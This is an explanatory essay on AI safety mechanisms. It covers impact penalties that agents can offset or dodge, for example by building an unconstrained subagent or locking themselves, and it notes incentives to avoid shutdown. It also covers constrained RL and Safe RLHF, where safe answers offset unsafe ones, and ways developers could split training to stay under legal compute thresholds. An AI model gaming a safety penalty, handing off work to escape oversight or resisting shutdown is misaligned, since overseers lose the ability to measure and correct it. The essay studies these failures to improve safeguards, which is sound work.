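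Suppose the intended effect differs from the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty of 2 per step. The designer has to reward the effect with more than 2 per step, or the agent will undo its work. With twenty steps left, the agent can either finish at once by knocking over a flowerpot, which adds 0.5 to the penalty at every step, or take four steps to go round it.

At a reward of 3 per step, the agent compares

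- knocking it over: 20 × (3 − 2 − 0.5) = 10
- going round: 16 × (3 − 2) = 16

and goes round. At a reward of 5, it compares

- knocking it over: 20 × (5 − 2 − 0.5) = 50
- going round: 16 × (5 − 2) = 48

and knocks the flowerpot over. The two routes are equally good at a reward of 4.5, so any reward between 2 and 4.5 prevents the offsetting and protects the flowerpot.

The safe range is narrower when the harm helps the agent more. If going round the flowerpot takes 16 steps instead of 4, the upper limit falls to about 2.6. If there is no way round, the limit falls to 2.5, and above that the agent would rather break the flowerpot than leave the task undone.

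The proposal can answer the objection only if the designer knows roughly how large the penalty on the intended effect will be. That is hard to know for a task as far-reaching as curing cancer, and a designer who fears that the agent will undo its work has a reason to set the reward for the task too high.

Lindner and colleagues raise two other objections, which this arithmetic doesn't affect. First, some tasks have no completed state, such as running a chemical plant, where an agent might earn reward in proportion to the rate of production. Second, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown. At a reward of 3 in the example above, an agent loses 10 if it is switched off with ten steps left.

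For tasks that give rewards only occasionally, Krakovna also suggested a variant of the inaction baseline that restarts from the present state whenever the agent earns a task reward. Once the agent has earned its reward for rescuing the vase, the baseline starts with the vase already off the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. The agent in the door example earns no reward until it reaches the store, so the baseline doesn't restart before then and the agent still has a reason to close the door.

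This baseline handles both examples, so it is more promising than either older baseline. It still needs rollouts at each restart, because otherwise the agent escapes the penalty for any damage already set in motion when the reward arrived. It also depends on how the designer assigns rewards. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline.

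### Lowering the penalty without lowering the impact

So far, the agent has reduced its penalty by changing the world back. It can also reduce penalties that measure what it is able to do, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), by building a subagent (a second agent that acts on its own) or by restricting its own abilities. Armstrong described both methods in 2020.

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor seven squares long, with a red button one square below the middle. It gets a task reward when any robot reaches the right end. The penalty is AUP with the stepwise baseline, no scaling, and a single auxiliary reward of 1 for the first press of the button, discounted by 0.9 per step. Pressing the button earns no task reward, but the penalty depends on how soon the agent could press it.

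At the start, the button is four moves away and the auxiliary reward is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. As the agent walks down the corridor, this rises to 0.9 in the middle and falls back to 0.656 at the far end. The agent pays for each change, so the walk costs it

2 × (0.9 − 0.656) = 0.488

Now suppose the agent can first lock itself out of pressing the button for ten steps, and that setting the lock takes no time. The value of the auxiliary reward drops to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.656 − 0.349 = 0.307. The walk then adds no penalty, because the agent would have to wait for the lock to open wherever it is in the corridor, so moving doesn't change how soon it could press the button.

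The agent can instead build a second robot from parts beside it and program that robot to walk to the right end. Building the robot incurs no penalty because the agent is still four moves from the button. The agent then does nothing, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline.

| Plan | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Walk down the corridor | 0.488 |
| Set the lock, then walk | 0.307 |
| Build a robot and stand still | 0 |

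A robot walks down the corridor in all three cases. The agent has reduced the measured quantity without reducing its own effect on the world.

Rollouts don't catch the second robot here, because while it walks, the agent stays four moves from the button in the simulation too. The inaction baseline doesn't catch it either. But under both methods, the agent avoids the penalty only if the robot ignores orders. Otherwise the agent could tell it to press the button as it went past, which would count as a gain in the agent's own abilities. A safety measure shouldn't encourage an agent to give up control of what it builds.

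Naiff and Goel conclude from Armstrong's work that, in general, an agent can use a subagent to avoid a penalty for gaining abilities but not a penalty for losing them, since it has to keep its own abilities whatever the subagent does. This is a problem for AUP, which penalizes gains to stop agents from acquiring power. Relative reachability with the positive part penalizes only losses, so a subagent doesn't defeat it directly. But a subagent can still help an agent become powerful, and a powerful agent can do a great deal of damage while keeping its options open. The agent may not need to build a subagent if it can persuade a person to act for it.

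An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as well, but it's hard to define a subagent in a way that includes a simple machine with a fixed program and excludes a boulder that the agent has pushed down a hill. Another fix is to penalise any increase in how well anyone could achieve the auxiliary goals, but that gives the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at things. Measures that depend only on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed long list of measurements, avoid this difficulty because it doesn't matter who caused a change.

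A larger set of auxiliary rewards might help too. In a richer setting, the robot would have to leave hundreds of numbers unchanged instead of the single number in the corridor example. Armstrong expected a capable subagent to manage this, but nobody has shown how hard it would be in a realistic environment.

The lock is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent wants to restrict what it can do later. Agents usually do this because they expect to be tempted. But the agent in the corridor would never have pressed the button, and it restricts itself only to change the comparison the penalty depends on.

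This objection has a fairly good reply. If something outside the agent computes the penalty, and assumes that the agent can always take its full set of actions, then a promise or a change to the agent's own program doesn't affect the penalty. A physical lock is harder to deal with because it is a real change to the world, and a penalty that ignored it would also have to ignore an agent breaking its own legs. Some self-restriction is also desirable, such as when an agent gives up a dangerous ability that it doesn't need for its task.

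### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language-model agent offsets its effects under an impact penalty. Naiff and Goel asked in 2023 how a language model could get around such a penalty, and the question is still open. They also suggested training models on human ratings of impact, and warned that a model might learn to manipulate the impact check.

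Overman and Bayati ran the closest experiments. Their method penalises an action when overseers score it differently from a cautious baseline action. It raises the weight of the penalty after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target. They tested it on 300 real software issues, with a coding agent that sometimes had instructions to insert a security flaw. Without the penalty, 55% of the chosen patches contained a flaw. With a target of 5%, 5.0% did, but the share of issues solved fell from 29% to 14.3%.

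These results are about choosing a safe patch from three candidates. Each issue was separate, so the agent had no earlier action to undo. The method was also tested on text-based games, where later actions depend on earlier ones, but the reported results cover ethical violations and reward, not whether the agent reversed anything.

The formula could penalize repair. It adds up absolute differences in the overseers' scores, so it penalizes an action they consider much safer than the baseline just as it penalizes a more dangerous one. Suppose an agent has switched off a failing test and is deciding whether to switch it back on. If the baseline is to do nothing, the agent may be penalized for restoring the test but not for leaving it off. A different baseline can prevent this. In the games, the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, which could be the repair.

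Other recent work uses no baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains small tool-using agents on examples of actions they must not take. An agent trained this way has no running total to reduce, so it has no obvious reason to offset, but it also has no obvious reason to repair anything.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without training a penalty. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change that the user hadn't authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

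This is a gross count, so if an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, the cancellation still counts. The benchmark checks the goal separately by replaying all the changes and looking at the final state, so an agent that did its task and then undid it would fail. The benchmark would therefore be a reasonable place to look for harmful offsetting in a model trained with an impact penalty. It would be less suitable as a source of training rewards, because an agent that restored the meeting would score no better than one that left it cancelled.

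## What happens when a safety constraint applies to an average?

When a constraint applies to an average, the cases an agent handles safely offset those it handles badly. The agent doesn't need to take an extra action to cancel an effect, as it would under an impact penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The standard model of such a rule is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds one or more costs to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, and gives each cost a limit. With a single cost, the agent chooses the policy π that does the following:

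maximise E_π[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E_π[Σ d(s, a)] ≤ α

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, d is the cost, and α is the limit. The sums run over the steps of an episode, and E_π is the average over all randomness, including the agent's random choices. For a self-driving car, d might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The second half of the formula is the expected-cost constraint.

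### A policy that is unsafe one time in ten

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. If the agent takes the unsafe action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The best permitted policy is therefore p = 0.1, which means the agent acts unsafely in one episode out of ten on average.

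The agent must choose at random to do this well, because always acting safely earns nothing and always acting unsafely breaks the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this can happen in any CMDP, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind always has a best policy without randomness.

Whether the constraint has failed depends on which harm it was meant to limit. Without it, the agent would always act unsafely, so the constraint removes 90% of the total harm. It therefore works for a designer who wanted to limit the total, but fails for one who wanted to protect each person from harm above 0.1.

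The constraint gets much weaker if costs can be negative. Suppose the safe action scores −1 instead of 0, though it is no safer than before. The expected cost is now p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent can act unsafely 55% of the time. If the safe action scores −9, it can do so 91% of the time. With a score of 0, the agent would have had to cut its unsafe actions from 100% to 10%. The constraint therefore achieves (1 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.5 of that reduction in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Efroni and colleagues rule this out by keeping every cost between 0 and 1, but some of the best-known methods for language models allow negative costs.

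### Cancellation between training episodes

While an agent is learning, its policy changes from one episode to the next, so safe episodes can also pay for unsafe ones. Let V_k be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. Efroni and colleagues contrast two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

- signed sum: Σ (V_k − α)
- sum of positive parts: Σ max(V_k − α, 0)

If the agent in the two-action example acts unsafely with probability 0.2 in odd-numbered episodes and never in even-numbered ones, the signed sum after 1,000 episodes is 500 × 0.1 − 500 × 0.1 = 0, while the sum of positive parts is 50. Efroni and colleagues call this offsetting "error cancellations".

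Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by proving that its total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so that the violation per episode shrinks towards zero. If the proof bounds only the signed sum, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it, the agent could break the limit in every second episode forever.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two solve a linear program to find how often the agent should take each action in each state, and for these they bounded the sum of positive parts. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which scale better to large problems and are more common in practice. For these they could bound only the signed sum, which is a weaker guarantee.

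A Lagrangian method puts a price λ on the cost. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its violation, and the algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. In the two-action example the agent maximises

p − λ(p − 0.1)

The best choice is p = 1 if λ is below 1 and p = 0 if λ is above 1. No value of λ makes p = 0.1 the only best choice. Suppose λ starts at 0.995 and changes after each episode by a tenth of the violation. The agent acts unsafely, so λ rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 1.085. The agent then acts safely for nine episodes, each of which lowers λ by 0.01, until λ is back at 0.995 and the cycle repeats. Over each ten-episode cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.1 and the signed sum of the violations is 0, but the sum of their positive parts grows by 0.9.

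Most practical algorithms adjust the policy gradually instead of switching between extremes, but they can oscillate too. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) simulated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which safety conflicted with reward. The standard algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout training. Changing the learning rate made the swings faster or slower but not smaller.

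### Guarantees without cancellation

The first repair came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used the augmented Lagrangian method, which makes the penalty grow with the square of the violation. In the two-action example, with a weight of 10, the agent maximises

p − (1/20) · max(λ + 10(p − 0.1), 0)²

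If λ starts at 0, the best choice is p = 0.2. The algorithm then sets λ to 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1, which makes p = 0.1 the best choice, and neither value changes again. With a squared penalty, the best choice lies between the ends of the range, so the agent has no reason to jump from one end to the other.

They proved that, for this method, the sum of positive parts grows roughly with √K. The proof requires an environment small enough for the algorithm to keep a table of every state and action. The designer must also supply a policy that is strictly under the limit and know roughly how far under it is. Their example is a race car that stays on the track but may be arbitrarily slow. The agent repeats the supplied policy for a while before it explores. Each update also takes more computation than in an ordinary Lagrangian method.

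The 2024 algorithm requires a strictly safe policy to exist, but that policy doesn't have to be known. Müller and colleagues added a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that restrains λ, both weighted by τ. With τ = 0.01, the agent in the two-action example would settle at acting unsafely about 11% of the time in every episode, slightly over the 10% limit. A smaller τ brings it closer to 10%.

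The proven bound for this algorithm grows with K^0.93, barely slower than K. Ignoring constants, halving the bound on the violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound of √K. In simulation, the algorithm did better than its bound once its settings had been tuned by trial and error.

Neither algorithm is safe in every episode, since an agent that knows nothing about its environment can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) guaranteed safety in every episode, with high probability, for an agent that starts with a known safe policy. The agent repeats this policy until it has enough data, then uses only policies that meet the limit under a pessimistic estimate of their costs. For an agent with no known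 safe policy, they bounded max(Σ (V_k − α), 0), which takes the positive part after adding up the episodes, so safe episodes still cancel unsafe ones.

Even the strongest of these guarantees applies to V_k, which is itself an average. An agent that acts unsafely with probability 0.1 in every episode never exceeds the limit, and its sum of positive parts is zero. These algorithms prevent one episode from offsetting another, but they still constrain only an average within each policy.

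### How Safe RLHF came to limit an average

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. They use its scores to train the language model to produce responses that score well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model C on the harm judgements. A positive cost means a response is harmful, and a negative cost means it is harmless.

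They began by writing down a limit on every response, C ≤ 0 for all prompts and all responses. Guaranteeing this with reinforcement learning is hard, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[C] + d ≤ 0

The designer chooses the margin d, and a larger d requires a lower average. The model was then trained with a Lagrangian method.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

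A margin doesn't prevent this. If the designer sets d = 3, the model can meet the constraint by lowering the first cost from −10 to −11, without changing the unsafe answer.

The scale of the cost model makes this worse. Dai and colleagues trained it partly as a classifier, so a cost is roughly the log-odds that a response is harmful. A cost of −5 corresponds to a 0.7% probability of harm, and a cost of −10 to 0.005%. Moving from −5 to −10 therefore reduces the probability by less than one percentage point, but it lowers the total cost by 5, enough to offset a response that is 99.3% likely to be harmful. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 49.7% for Peng's two answers, which describes them much more fairly.

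### Removing the credit for safe answers

Peng and colleagues' repair is to take the positive part of each cost before averaging. Leaving out the usual term that keeps the model close to its starting point, their rectified objective is

maximise E[R − λ · max(C, 0)]

The costs of −10 and +5 now count as 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model incurs a penalty. Numbers that can't be negative average to zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a zero average means requiring every response to be safe. The weight λ never falls, and it keeps rising until no unsafe responses remain or it reaches a cap.

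In practice the algorithm sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It trains the model on helpfulness alone for the safe ones, and on helpfulness minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not improve safety further, but training under the rectified objective reduced the number of unsafe responses.

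Their main experiment used the models Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They compared the rectified objective with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that also limits average cost but trains directly on people's preferences. They scored the responses with Safe RLHF's cost and reward models, and also had GPT-4 judge safety on a largely different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Unsafe (cost model) | Unsafe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
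|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| Rectified | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| Rectified | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of safe responses offsetting unsafe ones. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

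The average constraint was still quite useful. Suppose we use the model before training to represent having no constraint, and the rectified model to represent having no cancellation. Measured with the cost model, Safe RLHF then achieved 89% of the possible reduction in unsafe responses for Alpaca and 70% for Llama. Measured with GPT-4, it achieved 57% and 51%. GPT-4's figures probably deserve more weight, since the cost model was also used in training.

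Compensation explains only part of the gap. The rectified Llama model also had a much lower average cost than the Safe RLHF one (−12.43 against −6.92), so it was safer on average as well as more consistent across responses. The Alpaca comparison is better evidence of compensation, because the two models' average costs are close and the rectified model still gave less than half as many unsafe responses.

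Helpfulness rose slightly under the rectified objective and fell under Safe RLHF, probably because the rectified objective doesn't reward making an already safe response safer, so training can improve its helpfulness instead. SACPO made Llama even more helpful, but the resulting model didn't meet the safety limit even on average.

### Do other constraints stop the pooling?

Several later methods strengthen the constraint in Safe RLHF, but not all of them stop safe prompts from offsetting unsafe ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a model meets the limit in training only by luck. They set some prompts aside, test the trained model on them, and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead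 of a model.

This gives much better evidence about the average, but the limit still applies to the average. Take a model with a cost of −10 on half its responses and +5 on the other half. The mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound at 90% confidence is

−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4000 = −2.35

The model passes even though half its responses are unsafe. For the models that Chittepu and colleagues actually trained, however, the cost model rated at least 97% of responses safe. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, so a rise in the share of harmful requests could invalidate it.

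A fixed penalty avoids the need to adjust λ during training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) maximise the average reward minus λ · max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is now the limit. The formula resembles the rectified objective but takes the positive part after averaging instead of before. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each response.

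Their cost model makes up for much of this by scoring each response between 0 and 1, so a safe response can't offset unsafe ones with a large negative score. On 120 prompts written to get around a model's safety training, their model gave 14 unsafe responses and a Safe RLHF model gave 98. However, they scored the responses with their own cost model, and they had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

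Other methods use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst α of responses instead of all of them. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.1 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes would cut unsafe actions from 10% to 1%. The same limit on the worst hundredth would cut them to 0.1%. Costs can still cancel within the tail if some of them are negative. If one of the worst ten responses out of a hundred has a cost of +5 and the other nine each have a cost of −1, their average cost is −0.4.

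The strictest option is an almost-sure constraint, which requires every response to meet the limit with probability 1. With a limit of zero, the constraints give the following results for the model that has a cost of −10 on half its responses and +5 on the rest.

| Constraint | Measured quantity | Result | Can safe prompts pay for unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | passes | yes |
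| Average cost, 90% confidence | −2.35 | passes | yes |
| Fixed penalty on the average | 0 | no penalty | yes |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 5 | fails | only within the tail |
| Average of positive parts | 2.5 | fails | no |
| Almost-sure limit | 5 (worst response) | fails | no |

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a new model's costs with that of a reference model. The method in effect ranks each model's responses from least to most costly and compares the two lists rank by rank. It then averages the improvements, counting zero wherever the new model is worse, and requires the average to be at least κ.

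This uses the positive part to count improvements and ignore deteriorations, which is the opposite of what the rectified objective does. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and the new model has a cost of −12 on 90% of its responses and +30 on the other 10%. The average improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint at the κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although a tenth of the responses are now very harmful. They prove that average cost falls by the full κ only if no rank gets worse, and they report that deteriorations are usually close to zero by the end of training.

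Designers can also give more weight to the worst-ranked outcomes. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, the model in this example would fail.

In tests of several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs for each, the cost model classified 3% of responses as unsafe with a CVaR weighting, 7% with Safe RLHF and 8% with equal weights. A version that used only a single point in the range, as value-at-risk limits in banking do, averaged 12% and varied a lot between runs.

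The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower cost in the tail, so a constraint on the average would have favoured the model with more unsafe responses. The CVaR model was also somewhat less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the CVaR model's responses better in 28.6% of cases, Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

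Ranking the responses also discards information about which prompt each one answered. A model could become safer on questions about fraud and more dangerous on questions about self-harm, and the ranked list might not change.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes its answer. This makes the trade-off easier to adjust, but it doesn't prevent pooling by itself. If every prompt has the same exchange rate between reward and cost, the model can still give an unsafe answer when its reward is high enough.

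### The case for averages

Limits on averages are popular largely because the mathematics is manageable. In a CMDP, a linear program can find the best policy. A Lagrangian method can also find the best achievable value if some policy is strictly under the limit. When the limit is zero and applies to the average of positive parts, no policy can be strictly under it, because that average can't be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore used a penalty that only rises, instead of an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

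Limits on the tail also have a practical drawback. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple method that trains on the worst few per cent of responses has to discard all the others it generates. If it trains on the worst 5%, it discards 19 of every 20 responses.

A limit on every response may also be impossible to meet. A language model picks each word at random from a distribution that usually gives some probability to every word in its vocabulary, so a harmful response may be very unlikely but is rarely impossible. Training can reduce the frequency of such responses, which is a kind of average. The rectified models in Peng's experiment still gave unsafe responses 4% and 9% of the time. Pandit and colleagues rejected a limit on each response because training would then depend on the single worst violation,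 which they considered brittle.

The most serious objection to per-response limits is that cost models make mistakes. Under an average, a harmless answer with a wrongly high score does little damage, but under a per-response limit the language model has to avoid that answer. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait, but Safe RLHF's cost model rated this response unsafe.

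In a larger test, they took 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. Human reviewers confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94. Training a model to satisfy that cost model on every response would push it toward refusing hundreds of harmless requests. When Peng and colleagues scored a Safe RLHF model on other prompts, the cost model passed 91% of the responses, so the error rate must depend heavily on the prompts or on how the scores are read.

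Helpfulness didn't fall in Peng's results, which is some evidence that needless refusals don't have to be a problem. But the helpfulness score is also an average over prompts, so better answers to ordinary questions could hide new refusals of borderline ones.

A small positive limit on the average of positive parts looks like a reasonable compromise for many purposes. It allows for a few errors by the cost model but still restricts how often serious violations can happen. If the average of max(C, 0) is at most 0.1, then at most 2% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more. A limit on the ordinary average doesn't restrict serious violations in this way, because enough negative costs can cancel any number of them.

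The 2% could still all fall on one kind of prompt. If medical questions make up 2% of prompts, a model could answer every one of them dangerously and stay within the limit. A CMDP can have any number of constraints, so the designer could set a separate limit for medical questions, as long as someone thought of that category in advance.

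## Can AI developers avoid compute thresholds by splitting training?

Under a law with a compute threshold, a developer takes on legal duties if it trains a model with more computation than the threshold, and usually not otherwise. Unlike a limit on an average, this kind of rule doesn't let safe cases offset unsafe ones, but a developer might try to avoid the duties by dividing a large training run into parts that each fall below the threshold.

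Whether splitting works depends on which compute the law adds together. The European Union's counting rules catch most ways one company could divide its own training. They are weaker when several companies modify a model in turn, or when one model learns from another's outputs. California and New York have much shorter rules, which leave more for courts to settle.

### What a compute threshold triggers

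Regulators count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a typical large language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

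The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Regulators can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists, but developers plan their compute in advance, so they can notify the European Commission before training starts. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A provider above the threshold can therefore argue that its model isn't capable enough to warrant the duties the threshold triggers, and the Commission can designate a model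 below the threshold that is. A developer that split its training successfully would escape the automatic duties, but the Commission could still designate its model if it learned what the model could do.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and calls models above it "frontier models". Their developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this.

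| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Later training by the same developer | counts | counts | counts |
| Distillation from a larger model | the larger model's training doesn't count | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Affiliated companies | work on the provider's behalf counts | mentioned only for revenue | mentioned only for revenue |
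| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's threshold dates from 2023 and may change. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new deadlines and a new ban among the changes, but no new threshold. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August.

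### How the EU adds up a training run

The Commission will enforce the AI Act according to its guidelines, though they don't bind the courts. The guidelines' general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. Compute from separate stages of training is therefore added together. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model this year, releases it, and uses the same amount to train it further next year, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company has to notify the Commission. The total is the same if the company trains two models separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and merges their weights (parameters), because the compute used to train both counts toward the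 merged model.

Providers must also count the compute they use to generate training data with AI models, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have selected the best ten without producing the others. If only the ten counted, the provider would report about a tenth of the compute it used to generate the data.

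Some compute doesn't count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave)
- experiments that help only by teaching the developer's staff something
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in RLHF
- training the parent model in distillation

Most of these exclusions seem reasonable. A provider can't always tell public synthetic data from other public data, for example, and counting safety tests would give developers a reason to run fewer of them.

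The exclusion for distillation matters more. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a parent model, usually a larger one, so that the student acquires much of the parent's ability. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the developer uses 10²⁴ to generate outputs and 2 × 10²⁴ to train the student. The student's count is 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. Including the parent's training would raise it to 5.3 × 10²⁵, more than five times the threshold.

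The guidelines might still cover this when one company makes both models. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, and it treats a provider's later development work as part of the same model. On that reading, the student is a version of the parent, and the parent's duties extend to it. But the exclusion for the parent's compute would then make little difference within a single company. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the Commission or a court will have to choose between them.

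Providers may also use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. This allows for honest uncertainty and doesn't permit a deliberately low figure, but it means a provider can exceed the threshold while reporting a figure below it.

### A chain of small modifications

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, so companies that do ordinary fine-tuning don't count as providers. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

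If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A single modification using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes the modifier a provider. Four modifications of 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP use the same total, but each uses only a tenth of the original model's compute. The guidelines don't specify whether to add them together.

They also don't specify whether "the original model" means the first model in the chain or the latest version. If it means the latest version, the permitted modification grows at every step. After four modifications of 30% each, total training compute would be 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9 times the original, though no single modification would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

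The chain can even take a model over the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵. The second company added only 30% of the original compute, which is less than one-third, so it doesn't become a provider. The first company isn't responsible for what others do to its model. On a literal reading, neither has to notify the Commission.

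The Commission could decide that the modifications in such a chain were significant when taken together, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It could also find that the second company was acting for the first, or designate the model.

A stricter rule would add up the compute used in all modifications since the first model, no matter who made them. But the last company in a long chain might then become a provider after a small change, without knowing how much compute the others had used. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold when it wrote the guidelines, so the gap probably matters little at present. It will matter more if companies use more compute to modify each other's models.

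### Fine-tuning, distillation and affiliates in California and New York

California and New York use the same definition of a frontier model. Both count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this later training can push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. A single developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

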